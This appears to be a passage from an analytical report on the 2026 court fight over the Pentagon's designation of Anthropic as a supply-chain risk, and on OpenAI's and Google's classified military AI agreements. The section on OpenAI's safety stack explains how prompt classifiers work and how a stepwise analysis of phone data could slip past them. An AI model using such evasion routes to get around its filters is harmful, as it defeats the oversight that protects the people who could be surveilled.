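Anthropic had also argued that Trump had no power to issue his order. Lin rejected this claim because the company had mentioned four procurement laws only in passing, and because a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. The defeat may matter later because Lin blocked this order as retaliation and for denying Anthropic a hearing, but did not rule that a president can never tell agencies to drop a supplier.

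The company also lost parts of its case against some agencies. Four of the defendants, including the Federal Reserve Board and the National Endowment for the Arts, had done nothing to carry out the order, so Lin ruled for them on every claim. Five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had taken only interim steps. They won on one statutory claim but lost on the constitutional ones.

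Lin decided to set aside the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's directive and to issue a permanent injunction, leaving the exact terms to a separate order. In *Hesai*, the appeals court had left the listing in place while the Pentagon repaired its procedure. Lin thought that would not be enough here, because Anthropic did not fit the definition and correcting the procedure could not change that. She also refused the government's request to delay the injunction for seven days, pointing out that it had complied with her temporary injunction for five months without reporting any harm.

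Reactions to the ruling did not simply follow party lines. In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, a commentary for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) criticised officials for making flimsy security allegations and attacking businesses on social media. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepted that courts may review national security claims, but argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". That uncertainty is real, but it is a reason to drop a supplier, which Lin's ruling allows the Pentagon to do.

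### The refusal of a stay in Washington

In the other case, Anthropic asked on 11 March for a stay, which would suspend the FASCSA designation until the court decided whether it was lawful. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* contrasts their four-page decision with Lin's 43-page explanation of her injunction.

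The panel thought that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, but found that the government's interests outweighed that harm. The judges wrote that the risk to Anthropic was "relatively contained" and financial, while a stay would mean "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war.

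National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* makes a good objection to the second half of that comparison. Anthropic was not asking the judges to make the Pentagon use Claude, so a stay would have left military officials free to choose another model. The panel did have a reason for caution, because the Justice Department argued that FASCSA gives the court no power to issue a stay. The judges did not decide that question.

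They also said little about who would win. According to Jones Walker, a law firm, they acknowledged that the petition raised "novel and difficult questions" and that no earlier case was of much help. They put the case on a fast schedule and told both sides to address three points:

- whether the court had jurisdiction over the petition;
- whether the government had actually taken any of the procurement steps that FASCSA covers;
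- whether Anthropic could affect how its models work "before or after" it delivers them.

The panel's last question mattered most. Lin had found in March that Anthropic could not affect a model after delivery. The panel also asked about the time before delivery, so it could reach the opposite result on the same facts.

### From the argument to the ruling

Former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups and others filed 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic. Thayer wrote the only one supporting the Pentagon.

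The judges heard the case on 19 May, with 15 minutes for each side. Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both doubted that a court could second-guess Hegseth on this. Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

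The panel asked for more briefs two days later. On 4 June Anthropic told the court that it had received the Pentagon's answer to a request to reconsider the designation. The Pentagon evidently kept the designation, because by 18 June there was a second petition, No. 26-1162, which Anthropic asked the court to join to the original. The court agreed and ordered a further round of briefs that ran into August.

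On 19 August Anthropic sent the judges a new decision, almost certainly *Hesai*, which the same court had published the day before. The government replied a week later. The panel therefore had its court's latest ruling about notice when it decided the case.

### The majority opinion

Katsas wrote for himself and Rao on 25 September. He held that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that continuing to use Claude posed a risk covered by FASCSA, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse quotes his finding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under that law or the Constitution.

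Most of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in FASCSA's definition of risk. Anthropic wanted to limit the word to hostile acts, but Katsas held that a person can manipulate something without a bad motive. He is right in ordinary English, since a pilot manipulates an aircraft's controls without wishing anyone harm.

He then applied the word to retraining, which changes how Claude functions. A new version trained to refuse some military tasks would be a manipulated product in this sense, whatever Anthropic's motive. This reasoning holds even if Claude has no back door or remote off switch, so Anthropic's undisputed evidence that it cannot alter a deployed model was not enough in Washington, though it had helped the company greatly in California.

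The weakness of this reading is its breadth. Every AI developer retrains its models, and most train them to refuse some requests, so on its face the majority's definition also covers Google, OpenAI and xAI. In practice, a supplier's main protection is then the secretary's judgment about whom to trust. Katsas could answer that the secretary must still make written findings on whether the action is necessary and whether milder measures would work. Anthropic had also given the Pentagon a specific reason for concern by refusing its terms. But Hegseth's boilerplate under Section 3252 suggests that such findings offer little protection unless judges examine them closely.

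Frazier's objection to the majority's use of a dictionary is only partly convincing. Congress's purpose is good evidence of what prompted the law but weaker evidence of how far it reaches, since Congress chose "any person" when it could have copied "adversary" from the older statute.

On procedure, the majority accepted that Hegseth could act at once on urgent security grounds, and it held that the late notice to Anthropic was harmless. The spring reconsideration gives the second holding some support, because Anthropic put its case to the Pentagon and the Pentagon kept the designation. But Hegseth had ended his 27 February post with "This decision is final," and asking an official to reverse a public decision during a lawsuit is a poor substitute for a hearing before he announces it.

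The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term and that this refusal was conduct. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) states this holding in its title. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the opening of the panel's April order, in which the judges had already identified Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation.

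### Henderson's dissent

Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic because, in her view, the company does not fit FASCSA's definition of a supply chain risk. If she is right, Hegseth had no power to use the law against Anthropic, and the case can be resolved without deciding what his motive was or whether the late notice did any harm.

Henderson's vote makes it harder to attribute the result to party. Joe Biden, a Democrat, appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, but George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed Henderson. She is not indifferent to military needs in wartime either, since she sat on the panel that refused the stay in April and the docket records no dissent from that order. She and her colleagues disagree about how much a short statutory phrase can cover.

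### Where the two courts really disagree

Lin's and Katsas's opinions do not conflict on the definition of risk, because they interpreted different laws. Lin's concerned an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, and Katsas's concerned "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The opinions are also compatible on Anthropic's control over Claude, because Lin was mostly concerned with models already in use and Katsas with the next version.

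The courts do disagree about retaliation, though less than the headlines suggest, and partly because they reviewed different measures. Lin considered the Section 3252 designation together with Trump's order and the boycott, the two measures that look most like punishment. The appeals court considered only a designation that keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, which is roughly what a customer would do after a supplier rejects its terms. Hegseth may have removed Claude because of the refusal and added the boycott because of the publicity. If so, both courts reached the right result.

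But Lin also held that the Section 3252 designation was itself retaliation. Hegseth signed it on the same day as the FASCSA designation, and most of the reasons for both came from Michael's memorandum. The First Amendment applies equally under both procurement laws, so one of the courts must be wrong about why Hegseth acted.

The majority has the better evidence on that narrow question. Hegseth issued his ultimatum two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he demanded a contract term but did not ask the company to stop talking to the press. Lin can reply that newspapers had already been covering the dispute for weeks, and that Michael listed the publicity among the reasons the risk had grown. That shows the publicity made things worse, but it is less clear that a silent refusal would have ended differently.

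The courts conflict more sharply on due process, where Lin's position is stronger. Both considered the government's failure to give Anthropic its reasons and a chance to respond before the exclusion took effect. FASCSA's exception for urgent cases does not settle the matter, because a statute cannot override the Constitution. Lin also relied on *Hesai* to reject the argument that the failure was harmless. In that case, the Washington court had refused to presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. The Washington court's September ruling is therefore in tension with *Hesai*, which it had decided five weeks earlier.

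Neither court has to follow the other. The Ninth Circuit may find Katsas's reasoning persuasive if it ever reviews Lin's judgment, but only the Supreme Court could settle the matter for both.

### Rehearing and appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either before the same panel or *en banc*, before all the court's active judges. It argues that the case raises "questions of exceptional importance" and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, the circuit's own decisions and Lin's judgment. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its complaint that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also repeats its argument that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. It overstates the conflict with Lin's judgment on the definition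 of risk, where the statutes differ, but its comparison is fair on notice and retaliation.

Full courts rarely agree to rehear a case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear this one because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small sample, and Morse selected them because they came out that way. The dissent and the apparent tension with *Hesai* are better reasons to think the petition has a chance.

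The court had not announced whether it would rehear the case when Morse wrote on 20 November, and the Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing that month. If the judges agree to rehear it, they would ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment, but the designation would stay in force until they ruled against it or suspended it. If they refuse, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

It is unclear whether the government has appealed Lin's August judgment. It had 60 days from the entry of the judgment, so the deadline was probably in late October. Its earlier appeal, against the March injunction, was on hold until the Washington ruling. That ruling has now come, but a final judgment usually makes an appeal over a temporary order moot.

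Military contractors have little reason to wait for the outcome. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. No measure still in force requires a full stop, but a company may find it easier to drop Claude than to prove that none of its military work depends on it.

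| Measure | Does it stand? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to federal agencies | No | Lin's permanent injunction stops the agencies that acted on it from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's directive, including the boycott | No | Lin found it unlawful, and the government conceded that Hegseth had no authority for the boycott |
| Section 3252 designation | No | Lin found that Anthropic does not fit the definition and that the designation was retaliatory and arbitrary |
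| FASCSA designation | Yes | The appeals court upheld it on 25 September, and Anthropic's rehearing petition was still pending in late November |
| Chief information officer's removal order | In part | Lin found it unlawful where it relies on Hegseth's directive or Section 3252, but the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic's products under FASCSA |

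## OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI accepted the "all lawful uses" clause on the day the government excluded Anthropic for refusing it. Yet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the Pentagon had agreed to limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which sounded much like the two restrictions Anthropic would not drop. The published wording mostly suggests that these limits were weaker than they sounded, rather than that the Pentagon gave OpenAI what it had denied Anthropic, though OpenAI says it also kept technical controls that Anthropic lacked.

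### The evening of 27 February

According to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026), Altman told staff at a meeting on Friday afternoon, just after Trump's order against Anthropic, that a deal was emerging. He announced the deal on X a few hours later. Bloomberg had reported it by 10:12 p.m. Washington time, so the announcement came less than six and a half hours after Trump's post and at most about five hours after Hegseth's.

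According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Pentagon and OpenAI began working on an alternative while the talks with Anthropic were deteriorating. Tillipman (2026) writes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the whole negotiation took just a few days. OpenAI says it had not sought classified work before because its safeguards weren't ready.

The agreement covers the use of OpenAI's models on classified networks. OpenAI did not say in March what kind of contract it was, but documents released in September suggest that it was an amendment to the 2025 prototype agreement. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes such an amendment, dated 27 February. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, shows that the prototype agreement now runs to June 2027, a year longer than before, and its listed value has risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999.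 That figure does not indicate what the classified work costs. Agreements of this type are also exempt from disclosure on the government's main spending website, as Poulson points out.

### The published terms

OpenAI published part of the contract on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The excerpt's first sentence lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". Those protocols could limit how the Pentagon uses the system, but OpenAI did not identify them or explain who decides whether a use complies.

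The agreement bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Neither US statute nor Directive 3000.09 requires a person to approve each shot, so a drone that picked its own targets after passing the Pentagon's reviews would break Anthropic's restriction but probably not this one. The agreement also requires realistic testing of AI in autonomous systems, as the directive already did.

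OpenAI's third red line covers high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring. However, the agreement forbids the system to take over such a decision only if existing rules already require a person to approve it.

Under the agreement, intelligence work involving "private information" must comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and several other authorities. The Pentagon also may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of such information about US persons (citizens and permanent residents). EFF, a digital rights group, asks what "unconstrained" means and who decides, since a programme with modest internal rules is arguably constrained. Data bought from a broker might not have counted as private, in which case location records and browsing histories would have remained available.

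The Pentagon may not use the system for domestic law enforcement except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police, and other laws. This term also restates limits the Pentagon already had to obey.

### The March amendment

The gap over purchased data drew immediate criticism. Altman went back to Michael, and on Monday 2 March OpenAI published two more sentences. The first opens with "Consistent with applicable laws" and bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system to surveil Americans at home. In the second, the Pentagon accepts that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

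OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would not use its services without a new agreement. Katrina Mulligan, who heads its national security partnerships, named the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI published no contract wording for this exclusion.

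Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the amendment "a significant improvement" on surveillance but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's concession is surprising because its talks with Anthropic had reportedly broken down over purchased data three days earlier. Michael had complained that Anthropic wanted to stop the Pentagon using "any *PUBLIC* database", a remark quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place" and accused Anthropic of "personal vendettas", which implies that the Pentagon objected to Anthropic rather than to the limit itself.

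Critics think the Pentagon could accept the limit because it can interpret the wording to get around it. They object mainly to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", because the government usually describes its collection of Americans' data as incidental to another purpose. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, recalls that US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 per cent of them were Americans, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without "intending" to watch any of them.

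In the naval base example, a military office searches purchased phone data for sailors whom a foreign spy service has recruited. On a plain reading, the March amendment forbids this, because the office would be deliberately tracking Americans with commercial data. A government lawyer could reply that the target is the spy service and that the million Americans are incidental. The lawyer could also argue, as the government has for years about FISA, that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. This argument is weaker here, because the amendment mentions the "use" of purchased data as well as its procurement.

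The exclusion of intelligence agencies is easier to apply and harder to dispute. It would keep the Defense Intelligence Agency from running the search itself. Laperruque asks whether the agency could have another part of the Pentagon run it, and how the exclusion would apply in a joint task force where intelligence staff work alongside other personnel. OpenAI has not publicly answered either question.

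### Comparison with Anthropic's restrictions

| Use | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms | If the law or policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision | Forbidden outright | Forbidden only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Anthropic's ban stays. OpenAI says today's rules still apply, but the clause refers to policy without a date |
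| Mass surveillance of Americans | Forbidden outright | Intentional domestic surveillance forbidden, "consistent with applicable laws" | Anthropic's ban stays. OpenAI says today's law still applies, but the Pentagon could read "applicable" as meaning the new law |
| Bulk analysis of purchased data on Americans | Anthropic sought a binding ban | Forbidden if it is deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring | As for mass surveillance |
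| High-stakes automated decisions | Not among the two restrictions | Forbidden only where existing rules require human approval | OpenAI says today's rules still apply |
| Use by the Pentagon's intelligence agencies | Allowed, within the two restrictions | Outside the agreement | No effect, because OpenAI would have to agree to a modification |

OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon could not loosen a directive later and then use the model under the looser version. Mulligan said this was why OpenAI had insisted on naming the laws.

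The published text gives that reading limited support. Only the sentence on testing cites a dated version of the weapons directive, from January 2023. The clause on human control refers to "Department policy". The surveillance terms mention FISA "of 1978", but the year is part of the act's name, and Congress has amended the act several times since. *All Lawful Use*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that contracts don't usually freeze the law in this way. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, Bullock thought the contract seemed to hold the Pentagon to existing interpretations of surveillance law but not to its own policies, which it can change whenever it likes. An unpublished section might settle the matter in OpenAI's favour. Without one, the weapons clause looks very easy to loosen.

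### Technical and staffing safeguards

Responding to critics, OpenAI's Mulligan said that usage policies alone "are not a guarantee of anything". Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at the company, thought people at Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff", because the Pentagon would always have some power to interpret the terms. OpenAI therefore relies on controlling how the model runs, and claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

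Under the agreement, OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, in data centres, and not on "edge" devices such as drones or aircraft. This prevents the Pentagon from installing a model in a weapon that must work without a connection, for instance because an enemy is jamming it. OpenAI also says its agreement cannot support fully autonomous weapons because they would require edge deployment. This is an overstatement, since a cloud model can still direct a drone remotely, as Anthropic had objected. Only the safety systems or the weak weapons clause could then prevent this.

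OpenAI calls the layers of control around the model its "safety stack". They include classifiers, programs that inspect each prompt and block it if it seems to cross a red line. OpenAI may also train the model itself to refuse such requests. The company says it runs and updates the classifiers and can verify independently that the Pentagon respects the limits. Altman told staff that the government would not force the company to make a model do something the model had refused to do.

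A classifier should catch a blunt request, such as one for a list of protesters' home addresses. It would do worse with the naval base, where an analyst could first ask the model to group anonymous phone records by location and later match the groups to names. Each step resembles ordinary data analysis. The classifier also can't determine whether a phone belongs to an American or whether a court has approved the search unless somebody supplies that information.

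**Cleared staff.** OpenAI promises that engineers with security clearances will help the government and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". The contract amendment that The Intercept obtained allows the engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands (the headquarters that direct military operations). The engineers would probably notice a large surveillance project, because they might be helping to build it. But they can't read every prompt, and it is unclear what they could do about a use they thought improper. Altman told employees in March that they "do not get to make operational decisions."

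These controls are still the strongest part of OpenAI's case. If its safety stack works as described on a classified network, it can stop a prohibited use as it happens. Anthropic's restrictions were broader, but the company depended on the Pentagon to follow them. It told the court that it could neither see nor block Pentagon users' prompts.

The safety stack also makes the government's case against Anthropic look odd. Michael had justified excluding Anthropic partly by warning that it might disable Claude during an operation. But a supplier that runs and can update its own filters has more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had. Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removed that danger. The contract terms did remove it, but the technical arrangement seems to increase it.

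Tillipman's more important question is what happens when the safety stack blocks a lawful use. The contract allows all lawful purposes, but OpenAI claims full discretion over its filters, so each side has a basis for its position. In his January memorandum, Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which suggests how the Pentagon would answer. Altman hoped that good models would persuade the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected a competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

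### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon at one point asked OpenAI for a model that would rarely refuse requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) quotes the phrase "minimal refusal rates" from a version of the contract that the government released under the Freedom of Information Act. OpenAI says that this version was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the signed agreement does not contain it.

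It is unclear whether the version with the phrase was the final contract. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI had agreed to the contents of that version. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that it was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. A Pentagon official blamed "stray voltage or wires crossing".

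OpenAI may well be right, because the two sides could have changed the text between 6 February and the final deal, and government offices sometimes release the wrong files. Even a rejected draft is awkward for OpenAI, since it shows that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals, and the ability to refuse is the company's main safeguard.

### What remains unpublished

OpenAI says government rules prevent it from publishing the whole contract because the work involves a classified system. It ignored a request in March for specific contract language, according to The Intercept (2026). Some of its employees and outside analysts proposed that independent lawyers read the full text and report to concerned staff.

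Before releasing the February amendment, the government blacked out all of "System Oversight", the section most relevant to the safeguards. It also removed the descriptions of several new products that the Pentagon was buying. The published extracts don't define "domestic surveillance", "tracking" or "monitoring". No signed copy of the March wording appears to be public. When Axios reported that wording, the two sides had agreed to it but not formally signed it. In September OpenAI's spokesman said the signed agreement reflected the company's three red lines, but he didn't mention the March wording.

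The procedure for resolving disputes is also unknown. This type of agreement falls outside the law that normally governs disputes between the government and its contractors, so OpenAI has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but by then the prohibited use would already have happened. Termination may also be difficult in wartime. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

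OpenAI's broader reply is that elected governments should settle these questions. Altman was surprised that so many critics trusted technology executives more than officials who answer to voters, and said he was "terrified" of AI companies behaving as though they outranked the government. This is a fair argument against giving a company the final say, but a weaker defence of keeping the terms secret, since voters can't judge how officials interpret a contract they haven't seen.

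### Altman on the haste of the deal and on Anthropic

Altman conceded within a day that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". The following Monday he told employees that OpenAI should not have hurried to announce it on Friday and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He said he had wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry before the government took more drastic steps, such as nationalising a laboratory, and that OpenAI would "look like geniuses" if this worked.

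Altman called Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk "a very bad decision", asked the Pentagon to reverse it and urged officials to offer every AI company the terms OpenAI had received. Hegseth still signed the formal designations on 3 March. Altman's objection appears sincere, since he repeated it publicly at some risk to a new contract. But he had already given up his best leverage, because the Pentagon would have had more reason to listen if it had still needed a second supplier for its classified networks.

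At OpenAI's Friday staff meeting, an OpenAI official said that the Pentagon's relations with Anthropic had broken down because Amodei had offended Pentagon leaders, partly through blog posts that "the department got upset about". The remark is second-hand and comes from a competitor, but it fits the view Judge Lin later took that publicity was one of the government's motives.

### Staff protest and a resignation

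Many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic before the deal, and a few criticised OpenAI afterwards. Leo Gao, who works on keeping AI models in line with human intentions, called the added restrictions "window dressing" around a contract for all lawful purposes. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote that he did not think "this deal was worth it".

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had joined OpenAI in November 2024 to lead robotics and consumer hardware, was the most senior employee known to have left, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026). She resigned on 7 March. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) quotes her view that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She accepted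 that AI has an important role in national security and expressed respect for Altman, but objected that OpenAI had announced the agreement before defining its limits well enough. Altman had admitted something close to this that week.

### Effects on users

US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent on Saturday 28 February from the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), an analysis for the market research firm Sensor Tower. New US downloads fell by 13 per cent that Saturday, and one-star reviews rose by 775 per cent. Downloads fell by another 5 per cent on Sunday. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store, up from 124th a month earlier, and on 2 March its daily US downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

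The percentages are large partly because few people delete an app on a normal day, and Lee does not say how many did. Actual use changed much less. ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday, but by Sunday they were only 2 per cent below the previous week's level. Even that comparison may exaggerate the loss, because Lee gives Monday 23 February as the earlier date and people may use the app less at weekends. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3 per cent on Monday 2 March, and ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

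## Google's terms for military work and its employees' objections

On 27 April 2026, two months after OpenAI made a similar agreement, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for classified work. The reported terms give the Pentagon more freedom than the ones OpenAI published. Eight years earlier, Google had given up a Pentagon project because its staff objected.

### Project Maven and the AI principles

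In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage, partly to help with targeting. The Quint reported that about 4,000 employees signed a petition asking for a policy that neither Google nor its contractors "will ever build warfare technology". Several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, which ran out in 2019.

Days after Google confirmed that decision, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's *AI Principles*, AP reported. The principles listed applications Google would not pursue, including surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people.

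The pledge was narrower than the petition had asked for. Pichai said Google might still work with the military on cybersecurity, training and veterans' healthcare, and Fortune (2018) noted that it was unclear which weapons the pledge covered. Injuring people is not the principal purpose of a general-purpose model like Gemini, so the old wording might not have stopped Google from supplying it to the Pentagon, though staff could have cited it in their objections.

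Project Maven continued after the 2018 protest led Google to withdraw. Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone footage work, and Palantir now sells the system. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, US forces have used the system to select targets in the war with Iran, with help from Claude.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed both prohibitions. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, co-wrote the post announcing the change. Google's test is now apparently whether "the benefits substantially outweigh the harms", according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) by Alex Turner, a former research scientist there who campaigned internally against a Pentagon deal. The 2018 principles had included a similar test for technologies that might do overall harm, but they also contained outright bans. Without the bans, managers can decide each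 case when a customer is already waiting.

Hassabis later told staff that the principles "haven't changed", but their text had. He may have meant that Google still reviews projects for harm, which it does for at least some of them.

### The talks and the employees' brief

Google may have accepted the "all lawful uses" clause for unclassified work before Anthropic refused it. On 26 February Turner told colleagues about press reports that Google had accepted the clause, removed some of the model's restrictions and was "close" to a similar deal for classified work. If the reports were right, Google launched Agent Designer under a clause that had helped keep Claude off the same portal.

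The classified deal took another two months, despite Michael's confident remarks on 10 March. One reason was that some Pentagon officials did not trust Google to stay. The New York Times reported on 18 March, in a passage Turner quotes, that these officials remembered Project Maven and feared the company could "bow out again". A court brief that Google employees had just signed in support of Anthropic also worried them.

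More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google filed that brief on 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). The best-known signatory was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. Turner counts 18 signatories from Google DeepMind and says he recruited eight of them. Irpan (2026) stressed in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* that everyone signed in a personal capacity. The group also filed a brief in the Washington appeals court on 13 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket.

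The employees argued that even the best models "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", and that the government should not use them for mass surveillance of Americans. They also warned that punishing Anthropic would harm public debate and American competitiveness. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026) quotes their statement that there are "various ways to establish these guardrails", so they were not insisting on Anthropic's specific contract terms. Their technical judgement deserves some weight because they build competing models and spoke up even though their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

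Microsoft filed a brief in its own name, but Google, which owns at least a tenth of Anthropic, did not. Turner had urged Google's lawyers to file one. He argued that if the threat against Anthropic worked, the government could use it against Google in every later negotiation.

### The agreement of 27 April

Google and the Pentagon signed the deal at 4 p.m. on a Monday, according to a source in Bloomberg Law's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Information, a technology news site, first reported the terms. A Google spokesperson described the deal as an extension of a November agreement, presumably the one for GenAI.mil, since that portal opened the following month. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*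 (2026).

The contract itself does not appear to be public, and its most important terms come from unnamed sources.

| Subject | Reported term | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Classified use | The Pentagon gets access to Gemini through an API, a connection that lets other software send requests to a model | Google's spokesperson |
| Lawful use | "Any lawful government purpose" | The Information's unnamed source, and a source who gave Axios similar wording |
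| Surveillance and weapons | Gemini "should not be used for" either without appropriate human oversight | Contract wording reported by The Information. Google has stated a similar position publicly |
| Refusing a use | Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions | Contract wording reported by The Information |
| Safety filters | Google must help adjust them at the government's request | The Information |

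Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) drew on a separate source, which confirmed only the lawful-use term. On X, Turner repeated the points about vetoes and filters, but he had learned of the deal that night from a group chat, so he is probably not an independent source for them.

The Next Web gives the fullest wording of the clause on surveillance and weapons. It states that Gemini is not meant for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons, which covers picking targets, and "should not be used for" either unless people oversee and control it appropriately. Bullock, who also assessed OpenAI's terms, told The Information that "should not" has no legal force here. The wording shows that Google would not welcome such a use, but the Pentagon could go ahead without breaching the contract.

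The clause would be weak even if it were binding. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York, points out that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person approves a strike after the system has picked the target. The condition also follows both uses in the sentence, so it may apply to surveillance as well. In that case, Google does not even discourage mass surveillance of Americans as long as someone supervises it.

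In substance, Google appears to have accepted the "all lawful uses" clause with a statement of preference attached. Anthropic wanted binding bans, and OpenAI's published terms at least forbid some deliberate tracking of Americans. Bullock sees no such guarantee in Google's agreement, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. The comparison could change if the full contracts came out, because an unpublished section of OpenAI's contract could undermine its promises.

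The term on filters may matter more than Google's lack of a veto. OpenAI claims full discretion over its safety systems, so it can try to block a use that its contract arguably allows. By Bullock's reading, if one of Google's filters blocks something lawful that the Pentagon wants to do, Google has to unblock it. Google would at least learn from the Pentagon's request that it wanted to do something the filter was built to stop.

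Google can still turn down a separate project. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware. The reviewers knew what that product was for. They cannot weigh benefits against harms in the same way when the contract covers any lawful purpose and the customer does not have to name one. Under those terms, an officer may not need to ask Google before using Gemini to help direct a drone swarm.

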